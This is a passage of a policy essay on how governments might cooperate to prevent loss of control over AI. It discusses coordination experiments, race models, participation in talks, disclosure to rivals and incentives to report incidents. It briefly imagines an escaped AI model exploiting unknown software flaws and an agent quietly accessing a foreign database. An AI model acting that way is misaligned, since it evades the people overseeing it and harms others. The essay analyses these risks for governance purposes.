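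Each student's equal share of the target was €20. At a 10% risk, a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36 even if the group failed, so it made no sense to pay. At 50%, that student could expect to keep €20, the same as a student who paid a full share in a group that succeeded. At 90%, the figure fell to €4, and everyone was much better off if the group reached the target. None of the ten groups reached it at 10%, one did at 50%, and five did at 90%.

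People therefore responded to the danger, but even when the chance of losing everything was 90%, only half the groups succeeded. The other half came close, which suggests that their members had trouble coordinating and were not simply indifferent.

Communication might solve that. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players propose a group target and pledge a contribution before they paid, although neither was binding. The players were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

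Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions with ten groups each. In one, the players knew both the threshold and the loss. In another, the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. In a third, the threshold was uncertain, between 100 and 200 chips. In the last, both were uncertain. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain amounts after everyone had contributed.

| Version | Average contribution by a group | Result |
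|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 151 chips | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| Loss uncertain | 156 chips | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| Threshold uncertain | 77 chips | None avoided it |
| Both uncertain | 80 chips | None avoided it |

When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, a player whose nine companions had each given 15 could save €15 by also giving 15, which cost €6. Nobody had a reason to cheat, and 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged. Both failures happened because one person gave far less than promised.

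When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, players could no longer identify a last chip that would save the group. Each chip beyond 100 lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the chip's buyer, or €0.20 with the usual payment, but an expensive chip cost €1. The chip was worth €2 to the whole group, so each player wanted the others to buy it, and the coordination problem had turned back into a prisoner's dilemma. Players still proposed high targets, higher than when they knew the threshold, but most then gave less than they had pledged.

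An uncertain danger can still motivate people to cooperate. These groups gave nearly 80 chips on average, whereas purely selfish players would have given nothing. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and finds that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be before people are likely to lose control of it. Governments that tried to agree on a limit would be like the students who did not know where the threshold was. They might well announce an ambitious goal and then do less than they had promised. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the 2009 Copenhagen climate accord, which set a limit of 2°C but relied on voluntary pledges too small to meet it.

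In both climate games, the only reward for causing the danger is the money a player saves by giving less. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a prize. It analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a large prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

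Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%. They found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, but their rival's last move did. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

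Despite the paper's title, its evidence on falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need retesting. And the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an escaped model could hurt the rival too.

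Experiments like these show that ordinary people can fail to prevent a loss they all want to avoid, and they help to isolate the reason. But they cannot show how governments would behave when millions of lives are at stake. A student who risks €15 may gamble for fun, or give generously because the sum is so small. A government might be far more careful, or far less willing to accept a small disadvantage. Governments also negotiate for years, answer to voters or party leaders, can punish one another outside the game, and rarely know the odds. The climate games gave players equal wealth and equal influence over the result, whereas the United States and China each have far more influence over frontier AI than most other states combined.

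### Bargaining for advantage and waiting for others to pay

If two governments treat loss of control as an adversarial matter, each will see its own restraint as a concession and ask what it gets in return. Trading restraint for restraint can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, because states deal with each other repeatedly. At 5% and 8%, a state that breaks a deal gains 4.5 while its rival is still restraining. If the rival then races as well, each can expect to lose 8 in every later round. A government that cares about the future should therefore keep the deal if its rival would notice a breach. Arms control has long relied on the expectation that a breach will be noticed and answered. This deterrent fails if one successful breach would win the race permanently, so belief in a decisive advantage makes bargaining much harder.

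Bargaining also leads each side to compare its gains with its rival's. Political scientists call these relative gains, as opposed to absolute gains. Suppose A and B care only about the gap between their results. If there is an accident, both lose 100, so the gap is zero. If there is no accident, a state that races alone finishes 20 ahead. Racing is then better unless an accident is certain, because a disaster that hurts both states equally does not change the gap.

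Few governments can be that single-minded, but even a milder concern with relative gains matters. At 20% and 25%, a state that weighted the gap more than three-quarters as heavily as its own result would race even against a restrained rival. Talks that constantly compare the two sides' positions may strengthen this concern.

Equal restraint also looks unequal to states that care about relative gains. If both states stop training larger models for a year, the leader keeps its lead, and the laggard will probably want something in return for agreeing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because each state does better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two states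 is neither too large nor too small.

Governments that treat loss of control as a shared hazard have less reason to compare gains and can take useful steps without waiting for a matching concession. A state that makes its own models safer protects itself, and it may welcome its rival copying the method. The usual problem is free riding, or benefiting from what others pay for. Suppose an accident would cost each of two states, A and B, 100, and a safety measure costs the state that adopts it 1.5 and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. Each adoption is then worth 1 to each state. If both adopt the measure, the reductions add up and each state comes out 0.5 ahead. If only A adopts it, A loses 0.5 and B gains 1, so each would rather wait for the other.

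An offer to share the cost of safety research can stop free riding, but it will not stop a state that is racing because it fears its rival will release an AI model first. In Stafford and colleagues' model, paying for more safety research can even make a state more tempted to release early.

A state still gains by winning the race even if everyone calls AI a shared hazard. At 5% and 8%, A and B would still race if their diplomats described the danger in the same words. Describing the danger as shared can help if it comes with evidence that persuades both governments that the accident risk is higher than they thought, or if it makes them care less about the gap between them.

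Two large powers are also less prone to free riding than a larger group of states, because each would suffer much of the harm it helps to prevent. If the safety measure cost 0.8 instead of 1.5, both A and B would adopt it without an agreement. With ten states, a measure that cost 1.5 and was worth 1 to each would bring a total benefit of 10, yet no state would have a reason to pay for it alone.

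## Who has to be in the room

Two states can keep a deal more easily than ten can, but their deal may achieve little if the accident happens somewhere else. Strategic stability talks still involve only two nuclear powers, or at most the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons. Venues for common threats, such as the health regulations, are meant to include nearly every state.

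A state could qualify for talks about loss of control for any of three reasons. It may be able to create the hazard, because its companies train or release very capable models. It may be able to constrain the hazard, because it supplies chips or because developers want to sell in its market. Or it may suffer the harm without having helped cause it, as Australia did.

| Who is in the room | States that can create the hazard | States that can constrain it | States that would suffer it |
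|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Home to most frontier developers | American export controls, but no direct voice for Taiwan's chip factories | Two |
| Five permanent members | Adds Britain, France and Russia, with little computing power by comparison | Adds some mid-sized markets | Five |
| Nearly every state | All of them, including later arrivals | All except Taiwan, which has no UN seat | Nearly all |

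### Why two governments might be enough

Most of the strongest AI models come from American and Chinese companies, and most of the computing power needed to train them is in the same two countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organization Epoch AI, used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together had about 18%.

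Smuggling makes China's share of the world's computing power hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Counting by owner gives a lower share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' holdings at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

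China's models are much closer to the frontier than its computing power, which is a distant second on these figures. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored about 158. China can therefore create the hazard despite its smaller share of the chips.

The case for starting with these two governments appears in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese members of a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks among experts from different countries). In it, Kyle Chan argues that Washington and Beijing are uniquely able to act because models and computing are concentrated in their countries. If both required the same safeguards, criminals could no longer pick whichever country's models had fewer restrictions,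 a practice Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

Chan's argument is about misuse and needs a small change to cover misalignment, because nobody seeks out a model that will escape. But a developer might well move to a country that lets it release models sooner. If the United States and China had the same rules, the developer would have few good places to go.

### What diffusion does to a two-state deal

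Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an estimate from May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An estimate from October 2025 put the lag at around three months, so the gap does not seem to be closing on this measure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the lag is longer in hacking skills, at six to seven months. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

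Four months is very little time for diplomats, who needed more than a year for Biden and Xi's single sentence on nuclear weapons.

A model that trails the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. That is misuse, but an agent with the same skills could do it unasked. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but running one takes far fewer. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

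Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, concludes from this kind of diffusion that cooperation between the two powers is necessary but far from sufficient. Zheng points out that the nuclear non-proliferation system relied on controlling scarce materials, and doubts that limits on quantities or materials can work for AI. This seems right about models that people can already download, but too pessimistic about training, because the chips it requires are still scarce.

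Diffusion matters more for a weakest-link problem than for most other problems. Suppose each capable state has a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model, independently of the others. With *n* states, the chance of at least one accident in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If each state also has a 90% chance of turning out to be careful in the long run, the chance that all of them do is 0.9ⁿ.

| Capable states | Chance of an accident in a year | The same, if the two leaders halve their own risk | Chance that every state is careful |
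|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 81% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.6% | 35% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 38.9% | 0.5% |

With two capable states, an agreement between them can halve the danger. With ten, the same agreement removes about a tenth of it, and with fifty, almost none. As the number of capable states grows, it also becomes nearly certain that at least one is careless. The two leading states then have to spend more of their effort on AI safety in other states, by sharing methods, paying for tests or denying chips to a state that will not cooperate.

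The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assigns every state the same risk. The leaders have the most capable models, so their share of the danger is probably larger than two in fifty. They also encounter each new danger first. If a model with some alarming ability appears in an American laboratory in March and an open-weight equivalent follows in July, there are four months to repair the systems it could break into and to warn others. Beijing could probably lengthen that lag by telling its companies to stop publishing weights above some level of capability, since several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But China's companies have built much of their foreign following on open models, and Beijing would presumably want something in return for giving that up.

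### Chip suppliers, large markets and nuclear weapons

Taiwan, which few governments recognize as a state, is the most important place for constraining frontier AI. TSMC, a company there, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Beijing claims Taiwan and objects to its presence in bodies for states, so any forum that includes China will almost certainly exclude Taiwan. In the Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon proposes that China and Taiwan find a workable formula for coexistence within most readers' lifetimes, but AI talks can hardly wait that long. In practice, Washington would have to bring Taiwan's leverage to the talks. It can partly do this because US export rules apply to foreign factories that use American technology.

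This leverage is unusually strong now. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) says chip production limits the growth of AI computing because new factories take years to build. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. South Korea makes much of that memory, and the Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. These states can affect who trains large models, but they have much less influence over how carefully it is done.

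Countries with large markets have a different kind of leverage. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, recommends "demand-side" governance, in which importing countries set safety conditions for any AI system that operates in their markets. They could do this through certification, insurance or government purchasing rules. The report names Brazil, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea as states with this leverage. This is a good idea for products, but it would do less about an internal model that is not for sale, like the one behind the Australian breach, and less still about a downloaded model, which has no seller to bar from the market.

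Nuclear status is a poor guide to who needs to take part. Using it to choose participants would include Pakistan and North Korea but leave out Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Epoch AI judged that by May 2025 France, a recognized nuclear power, had only a marginal role in large AI computing clusters, as did Germany and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons. The criterion makes sense only for the case of a runaway AI system that gets into missile warning networks.

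### Companies hold the knowledge

Talks between governments alone would leave out the people who understand the models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 large systems built since 2019, found that companies' share of the computing power had grown rapidly while the share held by governments and universities shrank. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The developers who train the models, some of them on rented machines, also know things about the models' behaviour that no ministry does.

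Governments have started to acquire some of this knowledge. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes an executive order that President Trump signed in June. The order directs American agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days with certain frontier models before release. The framework reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

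Companies could join the talks as advisers to their national delegations, as weapons laboratories did in arms control. But those laboratories worked for the state, whereas an AI company that advises on where to set a limit has a commercial interest in the answer, and its competitors will want their own advisers. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, suggests borrowing from public health, where professional networks link laboratories, private companies and national authorities. This would suit warnings and technical exchange, but a network of experts cannot promise that a state will restrain its developers.

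### The wider venues in late 2026

Four wider venues exist or are under discussion, but none yet has both a clear mandate on loss of control and full American and Chinese participation.

| Venue | Stage | Is loss of control on the agenda? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Both established | Indirectly, under safety and human oversight | Opposed the panel's appointment, though Americans sit on it | Takes part |
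| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed, governance unsettled | Only in general terms | Outside it | Founder and host |
| Network of government AI institutes | Working since 2024 | Partly, through model testing | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks | Think-tank proposal | Yes, by name | Nothing to join yet | Nothing to join yet |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and review the evidence, much as climate scientists do for governments. The Dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military AI, a limit that is hard to apply to frontier models. In February 2026 the United States and one other state voted against the panel's membership, although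 the list included two American and two Chinese experts.

The Dialogue's subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, human rights, open-source software and the needs of poorer countries. Loss of control could come up under several of these headings without getting its own decision. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that governments negotiate a single roadmap with annexes they can put into effect, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. That would give loss of control a proper place, but risk is only one of the roadmap's three pillars. The others are the distribution of benefits and the compatibility of national rules.

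China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and several African states. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which describes the members as mostly Asian, African and Latin American.

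The agreement commits WAICO to making AI safe, fair and beneficial, which could cover nearly anything. Xi Jinping was a little more specific the next day, when he called for keeping AI under human control and offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The training may well matter more to most members than the call for human control. Of the founding states these reports name, only China has a leading frontier developer, so for now WAICO is better placed to spread warnings and skills than to restrain anyone.

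The network of government AI institutes has almost the opposite membership. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they replaced "safety" in the name with measurement, evaluation and science. Their specialists compare methods for testing models and agents, which is about as close as governments get to the technical problem. The network includes the leading developer state and important chip suppliers. China was not a founder, although Chinese institutions that do similar work would be natural partners.

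The Strategic Foresight Group launched its proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The compact covers four dangers: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch, calls loss of control the most profound of the four. Supporters at the launch included the heads of the Red Cross federation and the Inter-Parliamentary Union, as well as representatives of African governments. An expert from Concordia AI, a Chinese organization, spoke on a panel.

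Under the Compact, states would keep their own laws but agree on definitions of extreme risk, testing before release and a register of dangerous incidents. The GCSP article suggests that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours. It introduces the four dangers as risks that nobody disputes, then concedes that loss of control is the most debated of them and the hardest to define. American and Chinese officials could therefore sign the Compact to address cyberattacks and bioweapons, and mention loss of control only in the preamble.

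The Compact also has a technical weakness. Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group, would classify models as high-risk if the computation used to train them exceeded a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the American model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released half a year later, took about 6 × 10²⁴. The two have nearly the same score on the Capabilities Index, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover Grok 4 and miss Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. The GCSP article proposes combining the threshold with evidence of capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art, but a model that trails the leaders by a few months will never meet that condition. The Compact would therefore need another way to identify such models.

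### Legitimacy and responsibility

People who could die in an accident have a fair claim to some say in whether others take that risk. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) objects that a few people in a handful of companies are making choices that could affect everyone. Broad membership also has a practical advantage. An escaped model may rent machines in a country that has never trained a model, and that country's government is more likely to cooperate if it helped write the rules.

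Many governments could do little with a seat at the talks at first. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) finds that Latin America has no regional framework for AI, has limited resources and depends heavily on foreign technology companies. It considers binding regional agreements unlikely in the short term and recommends starting with a shared, non-binding classification of risks. This modest step would at least help officials understand warnings by giving them a common vocabulary.

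If many states take part, the discussion risks shifting to what most of them want. Most states have no frontier developer to restrain, and many reasonably care more about access to AI than about accidents with it. The AI summits have shifted in this way. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* notes that the Bletchley summit of 2023 concentrated on advanced capabilities and extreme risks, leaving wider social questions to bodies such as the UN and the G20. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. Such a forum can suit a leading developer, because a joint promise by a hundred governments does not oblige anyone in particular to delay a release.

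Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that a core group of states adopt a protocol on extreme risks first and extend it to everyone later. The protocol would require licences for higher-risk systems, confine very high-risk ones to a joint international laboratory and prohibit the most dangerous until adequate safety measures existed. The group would not have to wait for the slowest signatory, but states that join late may resent rules they did not write, especially rules that forbid them to build what the founders already have. Many states without nuclear weapons have made similar complaints about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades.

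Broad membership dilutes responsibility mainly when every member makes the same vague promise. An AI agreement could specify each state's duties, as the nuclear accident convention does, and base them on what that state can do. The United States and China would have to run tests, supervise their developers and report promptly. States that host large data centres would need the legal power to trace a rented machine and switch it off. A country with neither developers nor large data centres would have to provide little more than a monitored emergency contact.

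## What can be disclosed to a rival

A government that wants help with an escaped AI model has to tell other governments something about it. Negotiators in stability talks and officials in forums on common threats have nearly opposite habits about how much to disclose.

In stability talks, each side discloses a little in confidence and expects about as much in return. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, states let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors with a resolution agreed in advance (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The host therefore knows beforehand how much its visitors will see.

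In forums that deal with common threats, states are supposed to warn early and widely without waiting for anything in return. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, laboratories everywhere could start designing tests. The 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents works on the same principle.

Suppose a developer's model has escaped by finding an unknown flaw in software that most data centres use. The data centres need to know about the flaw, but a public warning would also reveal to a rival's intelligence service that the model can find such flaws, and show criminals where to look. A confidential message to the rival would avoid some of these risks, but the escaped model may already be running in a third country that has not been warned.

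Sharing remedies is awkward too, because techniques that make a model safer can also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind people rated highly. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful.

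### Safety research that rivals could do together

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks that a state runs when it works on AI safety with a rival:

- The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose other secrets. Researchers who want to estimate what an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
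- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then assess four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Could it make AI more capable? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a rival abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Usually not | Perhaps details of chips and data-centre security | Yes, by hiding a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
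| Shared protocols | Hardly, if they record known practice | Little, if they avoid sensitive subjects | Not directly, but states may push standards that favour them |
| Shared infrastructure | Yes, because the same computers and software serve other research | Sometimes | Yes, through tampering or misuse |
| Evaluation methods | Sometimes, through techniques that draw out a model's best performance | Yes, for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge | Yes, if joint tests give access to models |

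Verification mechanisms and protocols are best suited to disclosure to a rival. Verification means checking a claim that somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluators try to discover something about a model that people may not know yet, so their results are more likely to be worth stealing. Their methods can be valuable too. Telling a language model to "think step by step" once improved its performance on many tasks, so a tester who shares a trick like that also shares a way to improve models.

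Joint work on verification still carries its own risk, because a state that helps to build a verification tool may know how to evade it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for securing a model's weights or a common definition of an AI incident. They carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, but this also limits their value. Bucknall and colleagues rank areas of cooperation by risk and deliberately leave benefits aside, so their ranking is little help in judging where cooperation would do the most good. Both governments might learn more about loss of control from a joint test of whether models can copy themselves than from a shared glossary, but each would also learn more about the other's models.

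### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States once deliberately let the Soviet Union know about the permissive action link, a lock that stops people from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s, American nuclear weapons in Europe were kept close to the allied forces that would use them in a war, and officials in Washington worried that someone might fire one without permission. President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in June 1962. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, spoke publicly about the locks, partly so that Moscow would hear of them.

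The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). The United States had a selfish reason to help, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could have started a nuclear war. Both governments could see the benefit. According to Bucknall and colleagues' summary of Ding's account, the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

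Later locks were harder to share. Engineers built them deep into the warhead, so explaining one properly could mean explaining part of the bomb. This complexity is central to Ding's argument. A foreign engineer can copy a simple device from a description, but copying a complex one also takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working with someone who already has it. Weapons scientists from rival states have to spend time together to pass it on, and their governments will allow that only if there is already considerable trust. American and Russian weapons laboratories did work together on warhead security in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Washington did not share the locks with China that decade, and contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories collapsed at the end of the 1990s amid American accusations of espionage.

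Civilian nuclear cooperation between the United States and China was easier. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that it began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s and came to include safety and security. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. But by 2026 strategic competition had derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, although experts from both countries still met at the centre that July.

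Some AI safety measures resemble the early locks. A developer can explain how to keep an activity log that an agent cannot alter, or why two people should have to approve an agent's internet access, without revealing how it trains its models. Methods for changing a model's goals are more like the later locks. They may work only for one developer's models, and the engineers who understand them best also know how to make those models more capable.

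The analogy between nuclear locks and alignment methods fails in one important respect because alignment methods can make a model more useful, while locks did not make bombs more powerful. Washington could share its locks because the worst likely result was safer Soviet weapons.

The early case also suggests a way to address the fear of backdoors. Washington shared an idea that Soviet engineers could use to build their own locks, so they did not have to trust an American device inside a Soviet warhead. Chinese and American developers could likewise publish the design of a monitoring tool and each write their own version.

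### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of teams competing to build a powerful AI. They found that teams can take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, so openness does not necessarily make a race safer. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a more general model of two states and found that the effect depends on how much luck there is in the race.

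In this model, each state has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its technology will work without a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. Winning is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − *η*, where *η* is enmity.

Suppose the state with the better performance always wins, and both states know that one is ahead in capability by Δ. The leader then chooses a safety level of

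Δ / *η*, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The leader would like to be more careful, but if it took any more care, the laggard would do better by overtaking it. With the leader's safety at 0.5, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.05 to overtake, and winning would then be worth less than 0.05. Losing is worth 0.05 to the laggard, because it has a 50% chance of getting 0.1. If the lead shrinks to 0.225, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

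If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot react to a close race. It chooses its level of safety based on that capability, and the danger comes mainly from races between two weak states. By the model's formulas, if enmity is 0.9 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the average risk of disaster is about 27% when capabilities are public and 13% when they are private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this can reverse when luck matters more. Cutting corners is then less tempting for close rivals because it only slightly improves their chance of winning. States that learn they are far apart can still feel less pressure to cut corners. In an example they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only when their measure of decisiveness exceeds 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

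Nobody can measure how decisive an AI race is. Commercial rivals today are often only months apart, and a small lead gives little advantage, which favours openness. A race to a system that could quickly improve itself might be far more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suspect that states believe a race is decisive when they expect fast progress, so disclosing capabilities could become more dangerous just as governments become more alarmed about them.

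The paper illustrates the model with Cold War cases. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". If the Americans had known that they were hopelessly behind, they might have given up. But they had only a boast and some bad intelligence estimates, and they sped up. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, also in October 1957, gave the Americans real public evidence of a close race, and they sped up again. These cases fit the model loosely, because states sped up in both but neither ended in disaster. The missile case shows that a claim the other side cannot check may have a quite different effect from public knowledge.

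Knowing what a rival is doing is different from knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that share the risk of a disaster. When this risk is high relative to profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they cannot reliably see whether the others have stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will quit first. This is a good argument for the kind of verification that Bucknall and colleagues favour. A state could let its rival confirm that a large training run had ended without showing what the model could do.

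An incident report contains both kinds of information, as well as evidence about the danger itself. Government B's warnings that AI is dangerous are suspect because B gains if A holds back, as the game in an earlier section showed. B's admission that it lost control of its own model is more convincing because it embarrasses B. It may still fail to persuade A's officials, who can decide that B's engineers were careless and that A's would have done better.

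### The penalty for honesty

South Africa's government announced on 25 November 2021 that its scientists had detected a new variant of the coronavirus, which the WHO soon named Omicron. Within two days Britain, the United States and many European governments had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions in effect punished the country for its skill in finding new variants. Dutch health officials later found Omicron in samples taken before the announcement, so the variant had already reached Europe. The American ban lasted until the end of December.

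The governments that closed their borders to South Africa after it reported a new COVID variant had a reason, since even a few days' delay might have helped them prepare. But any health ministry that found the next variant would have remembered the closures.

If a state reports an AI accident, its rival might ban the developer's products, impose sanctions or cut off chips, and describe each step as a safety measure. Customers might leave and investors might sell. A government that already fears the project could treat the report as grounds for sabotage. OpenAI faced a mild form of this at the Australian inquiry into breaches that it had itself reported. The Australians had good reason to complain about the delay, but another company might conclude that OpenAI would have been better off saying nothing.

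Suppose a report costs the state or company that makes it *P*, while getting caught hiding an accident costs *C*, and the chance of getting caught is *d*. Reporting then pays only if

*P* < *d* × *C*.

After the explosion at Chernobyl, fallout made discovery almost certain, so *d* was nearly 1. For an AI agent that quietly accesses a foreign database, *d* could be close to zero. If *d* were 5%, a state would have reason to report the incident only if being caught concealing it would do the state more than twenty times as much harm as reporting it.

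Governments can change all three quantities. Better monitoring by potential victims and protection for employees who report what their company has hidden both raise *d*. Heavy fines for concealment raise *C*. To lower *P*, the European Commission has made clear that a company which reports a serious incident with a general-purpose model is not admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. American pilots have had firmer protection since the 1970s. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA.

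Two rival governments have no regulator above them to make such a promise. But they could agree that measures taken in response to a report must be proportionate to the hazard and end when it does. Under this rule, a government could block an escaped model's traffic until the last copy is gone, but could not ban everything the company sells for a year. Each government would have a reason to keep the agreement, because if it broke it, it would probably receive no more reports.

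### An incident notice, step by step

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By 17 November, the day before Trump and Xi were due at a summit in Shenzhen, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

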